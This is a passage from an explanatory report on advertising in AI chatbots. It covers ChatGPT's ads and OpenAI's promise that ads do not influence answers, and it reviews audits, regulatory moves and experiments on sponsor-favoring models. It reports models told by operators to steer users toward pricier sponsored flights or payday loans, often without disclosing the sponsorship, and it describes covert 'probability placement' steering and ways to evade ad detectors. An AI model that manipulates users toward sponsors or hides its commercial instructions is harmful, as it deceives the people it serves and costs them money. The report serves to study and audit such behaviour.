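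In August, Lane was publishing the new documents without ads to find out whether crawlers would read them. The 15% limit had already ruled out ads on 92 of 119 research papers and about half of the blog posts because they were too short. Lane considered shrinking the ads to fit but decided to leave those pages without any.

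## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of independent answers

Time's ads reach the model but not the human reader, and OpenAI does the reverse in ChatGPT. Since February 2026 it has shown people labeled ads below some answers, and it promises that the ads don't affect the answers. People outside the company would have trouble checking this.

### From a test to 89 countries

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would show ads to American adults who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month, and keep the more expensive plans ad-free. It began testing the ads on February 9. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI does not show ads to users if they say they are under 18 or it predicts that they are.

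By the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company said the ads had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers so far, and it extended them to 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

OpenAI picks the ads through a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, according to company documentation that Qiu and Mei describe. In a simple auction of this kind, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose Bank A bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and Bank B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Bank B wins with a score of 2.4 to Bank A's 2.0, and pays $2.50 per click. Relevance means how well the ad fits the conversation, so offering a higher interest rate does not raise a bank's score.

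In February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. By late August, it was choosing ads from the current topic and not from past chats or memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). Users can switch off the use of past chats, so the two descriptions may apply to different settings.

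Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* includes screenshots of the ads from May. When someone asked for the best self-driving cars of 2026, a Volkswagen ad marked as sponsored appeared below the answer. Under the ad, ChatGPT displayed a statement that ads don't influence its answers and a link to an explanation. A Hilton ad below an answer about sights in Washington had the sponsored label but not the link. Snyder, who works for an advertising industry group, wants OpenAI to show the same information with every ad.

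### Looser rules on topics

In January, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It published detailed rules in March and had revised them seven times by November 20, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). These were the main changes:

| Month in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice |
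| July | It specifies which health and financial products approved advertisers may promote, and where |
| August | It allows licensed American lawyers to advertise |
| September | It clarifies that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |

OpenAI now allows ads for savings accounts in the United States, so an approved bank can pay to appear below an answer about where to save. OpenAI still excludes ads from conversations in which someone reveals serious financial hardship. Its software therefore has to distinguish a person with $10,000 to invest from one trying to preserve the last of their savings, even if both ask about the same account.

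Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that the February launch post still contained the original restriction, although OpenAI had just updated the post to add new countries. The article also gives more results from SE Ranking's July test of commercial prompts, in which ads appeared on 26% of all prompts and 29% of those about healthcare. These figures don't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping questions, not personal health conversations. SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven was no closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a random one, which is a poor result for an auction based on relevance.

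Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, predicted that the program would change a great deal, because OpenAI had reserved the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". That was a good prediction about topics and formats. But OpenAI listed independent answers among the things that would "always remain true", and was still repeating that promise in October.

### Sponsored Agents

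On September 16, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. According to a Korean news report (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*), OpenAI is testing the agents with some American advertisers, labels the conversations as advertising, and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

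Suppose ChatGPT recommends Bank B's savings account, and the user clicks on Bank A's ad below the answer and asks Bank A's agent which account is better. OpenAI's promise doesn't cover the agent's reply, because it isn't an answer from ChatGPT. Willison (2026) anticipated this in January, when OpenAI published a mock-up of a chat with a cottage rental company. He wrote that the advertiser could presumably "influence the answers all they like".

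A sponsored chatbot that openly works for a bank is no worse in principle than a salesperson in a branch. But when it appears inside ChatGPT, the user moves from an adviser to a salesperson without leaving the app, and the label is the main sign of the change. OpenAI's ad policies allow it to remove ads that imitate ChatGPT closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product, so a sponsored chatbot will need a very clear label to comply.

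In October, OpenAI also announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they too have labels and stay separate from the image the user asked for.

### What the promise covers

OpenAI promises "answer independence," meaning that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also says that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user and that ads are always separate and clearly labeled.

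Read narrowly, the promise means that the ad below an answer does not affect the answer. OpenAI can ensure this by keeping the ad system separate from the model that writes the answer, as it has told the public it does. This separation already rules out instructions to favor a sponsor, like those experimenters have given other models.

Users probably read the promise more broadly than that. They would expect answers about a bank not to become more favorable when it starts advertising, and they might expect the advertising business not to affect how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI encourages this broader reading, since it introduced its principles by saying that responses are driven by "what's objectively useful, never by advertising".

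Even on the broad reading, the promise is only about advertising. It doesn't mention commissions on purchases, licensing deals that give publishers prominence, or a preference for OpenAI's own products. Nor can it cover the bank's paid bloggers, whose posts ChatGPT may find when it searches the web. Snyder's screenshots also show a menu beside an ad that lets users ask ChatGPT about the ad. The ad presumably has to influence that answer, because ChatGPT can't discuss an ad it hasn't received.

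A false promise of independent answers could be deceptive under federal law, as LendEDU's claim about its rankings allegedly was, but a regulator would need evidence that the promise was false. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this doesn't show that the answers are independent, because people who don't know about an influence have no reason to trust the answers less. In experiments reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants were unsure whether a chatbot's product mentions came from its training data or from sponsorship.

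Users can also suspect influence where there is none. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January essay by Schneier and a data scientist, mentioned widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that its responses contained paid placements, though OpenAI had not yet begun its test.

### An audit of who sees the ads

In an October article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discussed a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads. The analysis is evidently *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which the three researchers published with Ro Encarnación in August.

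The team created 91 simulated accounts, using neighborhood characteristics to represent people of different incomes and races. Across more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking's much higher rate came from prompts chosen for being commercial.

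Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. The effect sounds tiny, but over a difference of $50,000 it becomes

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

so the richer account would have a little over a third of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from OpenAI's system, from advertisers' choices or from differences in the conversations. They found no significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

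None of this tests whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising. The researchers measured who received ads and what the ads were for. They also found the ads clearly separated from the answers, which supports one part of OpenAI's promise, but an answer can favor a company without any ad appearing in it. If the team saved the text of the answers, a later test could compare how ChatGPT treated companies before and after they began advertising. Most of the 100,000 companies that had advertised by October are not among the study's 191 advertisers, and some of them presumably started after the study.

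### How answers could change without an order

Advertising could affect ChatGPT's answers even if nobody at OpenAI told it to favor a sponsor. dfewer argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that the advertiser becomes a second customer, whose needs developers will start to serve. Several ordinary business decisions could lead to this, though there is no public evidence that any of them has biased ChatGPT.

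Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model. One tells the user which savings account is best, and the other describes three good accounts and suggests comparing offers. Users rate the versions equally but click on more ads after the second, because they still have to choose an account. If OpenAI chooses between the versions partly by revenue, ChatGPT will become less likely to say which product is best. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Those commitments leave open which version it would choose when two seem equally good for users and one earns more.

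Advertising also creates an incentive to steer conversations toward topics where ads can appear. Ads can run beside a conversation about credit cards but not beside one about serious debt. If someone with money trouble asks for a new card, a good adviser might ask about their debts first. A model that recommends cards without asking about debts keeps the conversation eligible for ads. The model could also suggest follow-up questions that lead toward shopping.

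Shopping features can earn money without ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that ChatGPT has offered shopping with Etsy, Shopify and Walmart. If every participating seller paid the same commission, the developer would have little reason to favor one over another, but it would still earn more when the assistant recommended a participating shop over an outside one, or buying a new product over repairing an old one. Snyder points out that such arrangements are harder for users to notice than a standard ad.

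The last possibility is reluctance to criticize advertisers. A bank that spends millions on ads probably has a contact at the company who will listen if ChatGPT misstates its fees, while its rivals may have only a feedback button. If staff correct errors that hurt advertisers within a day but take a month to correct others, the answers will favor advertisers even though every correction is accurate.

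These incentives have limits. The ads bring in $1 billion a year, less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Many users never see ads, so ad revenue per user who does must be higher, but OpenAI still can't afford to lose many subscribers over biased answers.

Advertising could also pay for better answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that sets the quality of its answers, the amount of advertising and the price of subscriptions together. In the model, ad revenue can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But ads can also make the middle plans less useful, which lets the company charge more for its ad-free plan. Some users whose service is funded entirely by ads gain, while people who pay for plans with fewer or no ads lose. The model is theoretical and uses no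 data from ChatGPT, but it shows that advertising can change the quality of answers without favoring any brand.

### A test of independence

The obvious test is to compare ChatGPT's answers about a bank before and after the bank starts buying ads. Researchers would write several hundred differently worded questions about savings, ask each one repeatedly from new accounts, and have the answers scored by people who don't know who advertises. They should count criticisms as well as recommendations, because an assistant could recommend the bank as often as before but stop mentioning the penalty for early withdrawal.

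OpenAI might release a new model during the same months, so the researchers also need a similar bank that doesn't advertise. Suppose they get these invented results:

| Answers recommending the bank | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that starts to buy ads | 24% | 31% | +7 points |
| Similar bank that buys none | 24% | 28% | +4 points |

The ads might account for the extra three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 6,800 answers for each bank in each period, or roughly 27,000 in all. A sample of that size is feasible, since the audit of who sees ads involved more than four times as many conversations.

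However, a bank that starts to advertise in ChatGPT may also be paying for articles and reviews, which could explain the three points. A better test would switch the ads on and off at random while everything else stayed the same. A bank could do this by buying ads only in randomly chosen weeks. OpenAI and its partners are already exploring experiments that compare geographic areas to measure how ads affect sales. Researchers could ask ChatGPT about the advertisers in the same areas.

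Comparing answers that have the bank's ad below them with answers that don't would not by itself show whether the ads influence the answers. OpenAI matches ads to conversations, and some advertisers can give it phrases to avoid. If the bank keeps its ads away from conversations about hidden fees, the ads will tend to appear below more favorable answers even if they have no influence on them.

Running ads in randomly chosen weeks would reveal an influence that starts and stops with the ads, but not one that OpenAI had trained into the model, because the trained model would answer the same way every week. Comparing the free version with an ad-free plan could miss trained influence too, since both may use models trained on the same data. And if ChatGPT had begun promoting savings accounts more in general, both banks in the table would gain and the estimated effect could be zero. Detecting that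 change would require a large set of answers saved before February 2026.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes limited visibility and unrepresentative samples as common problems of auditing from outside. Outsiders auditing ChatGPT lack a full list of when each company began advertising and how much it spent. They also don't know what real users ask, which measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions of a model, or which corrections its advertisers have requested. OpenAI has or could collect all of this information, and it could let an independent auditor publish the audit's results without revealing any advertiser's budget.

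### Senator Markey's questions

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement, US Senator Markey (2026) asked for some of this information in a letter to OpenAI and warned that companies could pay a developer to train a chatbot "more heavily on certain commercial content". The developer would then be selling extra weight in the training corpus, and users would have no way to know.

Markey asked whether OpenAI had signed, or planned to sign, any deal "for advertising purposes" that would affect ChatGPT's training or product recommendations. He also asked whether it planned to put paid recommendations into answers, what it would tell users if a commercial relationship influenced a response, and whether it had tested recommendations for manipulation. He wanted OpenAI to commit not to let such deals shape training in ways that steer users without clear disclosure. A company might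 read "for advertising purposes" to exclude a licensing deal that gives a publisher prominence as part of its payment.

Senator Markey requested written replies by February 12. OpenAI addressed several of the same points in its launch post on February 9. It explained who would see ads, how to opt out, and that past chats could affect which ads appeared, and it repeated that ads don't influence answers. It didn't mention agreements that affect training. A plain "no" to Markey's question would go further than the published promise, because it would cover payments to change the model as well as ads shown beside its answers.

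Markey sent similar questions to Anthropic, including the one about training.

### Other developers' policies

Google was already showing ads around AI answers when OpenAI made its announcement. It put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the summary, and Google chooses them with its existing auction. An ad inside the summary is closer to the answer than any ad placement OpenAI has described for ChatGPT. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its separate assistant app, according to Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, published in Fortune.

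Microsoft's approach resembles OpenAI's. It sells ads in its Copilot assistant and, according to Qiu and Mei's summary of its policy, keeps them separate from the unpaid response. Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, according to Schneier, well before it blocked Time's ads.

Anthropic's policy is the strictest of these. In Qiu and Mei's summary, the company promises that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and that the responses won't include product placements nobody asked for. Anyone can check the first promise by using Claude. The second is as hard to verify from outside as OpenAI's promise, although a company that sells no ads has less reason to break it. The second promise also refers only to advertisers, so it might not cover a shop that paid Anthropic a commission when Claude helped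 someone buy a product.

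## Experiments with models that favor sponsors

OpenAI says it keeps advertising away from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Researchers, by contrast, have used the system prompt to ask models to favor a sponsor, then recorded what the models recommend. Other teams have tested whether people using such models notice the favoritism.

### Flights with a commission

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few sponsoring airlines, whose tickets earned the site a commission, and encouraged but didn't require the model to favor them. A user then asked for help with a trip. The model could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so a model's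 existing preference for an airline wouldn't distort the results.

The experiment included 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

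In a second experiment, the user asked the model to book a particular unsponsored flight. GPT-4o judged whether each reply mentioned the sponsored flight, praised it more than the requested flight, or did not mention the sponsorship. The last two columns below cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and average the published figures across users and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight when asked for advice | Praised it above the requested flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
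|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Claude was the least likely of these models to recommend the expensive flight, and it hardly ever praised it. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship, which users would have had no other way to discover. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies.

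An operator can't always stop a model from favoring sponsors by telling it to put customers first. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

### The replication

In May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

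These percentages depend heavily on which model judges the replies. GPT-4o counted 47% of the open models' 1,000 replies as recommending the sponsored flight, but two other models counted 65% and 71% of the same replies. The judges agreed least about whether a reply hid the sponsorship, so the last column of the table above is probably the least reliable. An early run of the replication produced a rate of 4.7% because the judge used up its 64-token limit on reasoning before giving a verdict.

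Wu and colleagues also told the models how much money the user had and how large the commission was, and fitted the results to this formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_0-c_1}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_1$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the user's wealth, and $r$ is the commission rate. A large $\beta$ means the model's recommendations depend strongly on what the user can afford, and a large $\gamma$ means they depend strongly on the site's income. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

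The replication found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when users had $500 and couldn't afford it, and in about 90% when they had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed these rates. A higher commission may therefore not make the model itself recommend a sponsor more often, though the operator could write a stronger instruction in return for the money.

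*Just Ask for a Table* also reports that its value of $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. But the two numbers may be on different scales. The original values all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities. In the formula, 0.81 corresponds to a probability of 69%. The replication is stronger evidence for the general finding than for such a close match.

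### Payday loans

In another experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose system prompt contained instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

In this experiment, a program rather than a judge checked the replies. It searched each one for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a reply that warned the user against payday loans as promoting them. Based on a check of 30 replies, *Just Ask for a Table* estimates that such errors inflated the count by less than 2%. But 30 replies are too few to establish that, because even if none of them contained an error, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

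The original study gives better evidence that models can refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while the other nine models tested suggested them in at least 60%. Wu and colleagues told the models to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could leave them out without disobeying the operator.

### Asking for a table

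The replication also tested four short requests that users could add to their question about flights:

| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
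| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request, which combined a table with an instruction to choose by price, worked best. The cheapest flight was always the unsponsored one. Nobody tested asking for a table alone, but asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the open models, so most of the improvement may have come from the instruction to choose by price.

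For savings accounts, a user could likewise ask for a table of interest rates and withdrawal penalties, and then for the account with the highest rate that allows withdrawals. This would help if the assistant had found Bank B's better account, but not if a paid ranking had kept Bank B out of the documents the assistant retrieved, because the table would leave it out too. The request is also less useful when quality is hard to compare in a table, as with financial advisers or therapists.

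The replication didn't include these requests in the payday loan experiment. Someone who urgently needs money may not think to ask for a comparison, and a table of payday lenders would only help them find the cheapest bad loan. *Just Ask for a Table* concludes that safety training is the only available control in this case.

Newer and larger models don't reliably treat users better. In tests by Wu and colleagues, larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than smaller ones, and larger GPT models did modestly better. But larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models were more likely to favor the sponsor. In the replication, the two highest rates, 81% and 73%, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026. When helping with a math problem, GPT-4o promoted a sponsored study service in 4 of 100 trials, compared with 58 for GPT-3.5, but the two had identical scores on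 payday loans. Developers have since released models that neither study covers.

### Who notices ads inside answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked out a user's interests from the conversation, picked a related product and mentioned it in the answer. Their paper, *GenAI Advertising*, is an early version of *Ads that Talk Back*. They recruited 200 American adults online and kept 179 after removing those who rushed, never used the chatbot or withdrew. Participants thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

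Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw ads in answers marked with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. In each group, about half used GPT-4o and half used GPT-3.5. The chatbot mentioned advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average.

In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those who saw labeled answers didn't notice the label, and hardly anyone clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot to stop showing ads than clicked the label, so a chatbot may need to be able to explain its ads and turn them off when asked.

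People rated the GPT-4o version with unlabeled ads highest for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, above the version without ads. This doesn't show that ads improved the answers. When an AI judge compared a smaller model's answers with and without ads on a standard test, the ones with ads scored lower in every category. With only about 30 people in each group, some of the difference in people's ratings may be chance. Labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made them less inclined to follow its suggestions, even though many people didn't notice the labels.

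In Fast Company Middle East's *You may not notice if an AI chatbot responds with ads*, the researchers suggest that users be more suspicious of new or little-known brands, because models learn mostly about popular ones. That might help users spot a paid recommendation for an obscure diet app, but it wouldn't help with a large bank that pays to be recommended more often.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments comparing answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. People tended to dislike the positions that made ads easiest to see. When the ads were labeled, preferences shifted toward the end of the answer, roughly where OpenAI puts ads in ChatGPT. An operator that relied only on users' ratings would therefore have little reason to make its ads conspicuous. Replacing people with AI judges in such tests would be risky, because even the most consistent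 of eight models reversed about a quarter of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

### Hidden and labeled persuasion

A model that promotes a product has more effect than an ad that only appears in an answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly selected one in five books to be sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Most participants talked to one of five AI models, and the rest used an ordinary search page.

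| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

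People who noticed no bias count as having zero accuracy in the last column, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22% of those who talked to the chatbot that openly argued for sponsored books noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Based on the published standard errors, the reduction could have been anywhere from zero to 12 percentage points. The people who saw labels also took part about three weeks later than the others, which slightly weakens the comparison. Still, more than half of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote some books chose one of those books.

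One reason may be that much of the models' persuasion came from how they described the unsponsored books. Their caveats about these books and flat descriptions of them predicted people's choices better than their praise for the sponsored books did. A label on Bank A's account has the same weakness, because the user can't learn from it that the assistant also had a reason to sound doubtful about Bank B.

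Human advisers in Cain's experiments exaggerated more when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. The models in this experiment did not exaggerate more, and they used nearly the same techniques with and without labels. The main difference was that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which is roughly Coase's argument.

About a third of participants chose to keep their book rather than take a dollar, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had argued for the sponsored books, and by one point among people who had used the search page. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. The experiment measures how far a model can redirect people's choices, but not how much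 a buyer would lose if the sponsored product were worse.

Disclosure may work better when it includes the chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label alone gave them no useful information.

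An assistant could similarly tell users that "the operator has told me to recommend Bank A's account whenever it fits". This would explain the whole answer, including any doubts about Bank B, which the word "Sponsored" doesn't do. But the experiment was about politics, lasted for a single conversation, and tested the disclosure of intent, method and concealment together. Half the persuasive effect remained despite the disclosure. People might stop reading such notices after seeing them every day, and the notice helps only if the operator reports its instructions honestly.

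*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on a chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear. Labels that described this tendency slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

### Software that looks for ads

Software might find ads in AI answers that people miss. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several detectors on answers from real AI search engines. Other AI models had inserted the ads, because the researchers knew of no public collection of real ones.

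To imitate an advertiser trying to avoid detection, they then had newer models rewrite the ads in four styles, each either overt or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason. A covert, rational ad might mention a travel company as one sensible option and give its low prices as the reason. The table shows the share of the ads each detector found.

| Detector | Original ads | Overt, emotional ads | Covert, rational ads |
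|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labeling each word or piece of a word | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| ModernBERT, checking pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, checking pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, a simple word-based method | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

ModernBERT and MiniLM are small language models, and the random forest is even simpler. Simple detectors are useful because an ad blocker would ideally run on a phone or laptop, but they were the easiest to fool. The best detector performed well, but the experiment didn't allow an ad to be rewritten repeatedly until it passed, as a real advertiser could do.

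False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in these tests, where about 31% of answers contained ads. If only 1% of answers contained ads, there would be 100 in every 10,000. Based on the published figures, the best detector would find about 99 of these covert ads and wrongly flag about 22 clean answers. The random forest would find 43 and wrongly flag about 530. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

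All of these detectors search for promotional text added to an answer. They can't detect whether a payment from Bank A made an ordinary recommendation of Bank A slightly more likely.

### Steering without a visible ad

Camargo calls this kind of influence "probability placement". The word bonuses described earlier can make a model more likely to recommend Bank A, describe it as reliable, or mention its rivals' drawbacks. Camargo shows that this is technically feasible but offers no evidence that any major developer does it secretly.

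Suppose an unsteered model recommends Bank A in 30% of its answers about savings, and a bonus raises this to 35%, which requires only $\lambda s \approx 0.23$ in the earlier formula. An auditor who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of steering asks one question about savings, and the model recommends Bank A. This answer is $0.35/0.30 \approx 1.17$ times as likely with steering as without it, so the auditor's estimate should rise only to about 11.5%.

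Twenty answers also do little to show whether a model has been steered. On average, the steered model would recommend Bank A seven times and the unsteered model six times, but the unsteered model would recommend it seven or more times by chance in about 39% of such tests.

To do better, the auditor needs a large sample of answers from the assistant and an equally large sample from an unsteered version. If the unsteered model recommends the bank at a rate of $p_0$ and the steered one at $p_1$, the number of answers needed from each is approximately

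$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the unsteered rate is 30%, the auditor needs:

| Rate with steering | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 90 |
| 40% | about 350 |
| 35% | about 1,400 |
| 32% | about 8,400 |
| 31% | about 33,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it, so an operator can make steering much harder to detect by weakening it. The operator could still earn a lot, because a shift of two percentage points would mean 20,000 extra recommendations in a million conversations.

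The auditor may need more answers than the table suggests. If they check 100 banks at the 5% level, about five will look suspicious even if nobody is steering the answers. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of answers needed to detect a five-point shift from about 1,400 to 3,300 per version for each bank. The auditor should also vary the questions, because 1,400 answers to one question might reflect only a quirk of its wording. Answers to the same wording tend to be similar, so each repeat adds less information than a new question would.

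*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether AI models favor the companies that made them. One experiment asked how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied the company tagged in the question. It collected 21,000 responses per model. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the question tagged Anthropic, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no such preference for OpenAI.

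Finding an unsteered version for comparison is often harder than collecting the assistant's answers. If the assistant runs on an open model, the auditor can run a separate copy and compare the two. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause might be an innocent edit to the system prompt or different search results. For a closed model, Camargo proposes asking the assistant to compare Bank A with Bank B, then Bank B with Bank A, while controlling for the facts about each. An auditor could also describe two identical accounts and swap the banks' names. If the assistant keeps choosing Bank A, the name is affecting its choice, though the test doesn't show why.

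Camargo suggests identifying the cause by running models on secure hardware that produces a signed record of the model, the adjustments to its word scores and the other software in use. The record could prove that the operator ran the system it had declared, but someone would still have to inspect the adjustments and decide whether they were acceptable.

Operators may not know how much they are steering people, because their usual tests don't measure it. *TourMart* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing AI travel agents, points out that companies typically test whether a message leads to more bookings. Such a test counts a booking the same whether the agent found the traveler a better trip or steered them to a worse one with a higher commission.

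## The 2026 federal proposal on undisclosed steering of AI answers

An operator that secretly steers an assistant toward a sponsor gives it a goal that users don't know about. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat hidden goals as deception under Section 5, though its main concern was politics. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (91 Fed. Reg. 41638, 2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it markets a model as accurate and then steers its answers toward a goal other than accuracy.

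President Trump requested the statement in an executive order in December 2025. The order told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models", according to TechFreedom (2026), a think tank. The agency released its proposal on July 1 after a 2-0 vote and took comments until July 31. It does not appear to have issued a final or amended version by early December 2026. There is also no sign of a court challenge, which would be hard to bring against a proposal. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that even a final version wouldn't create new legal obligations. It would tell companies how the FTC plans to apply an existing law.

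### From a slogan to a deception case

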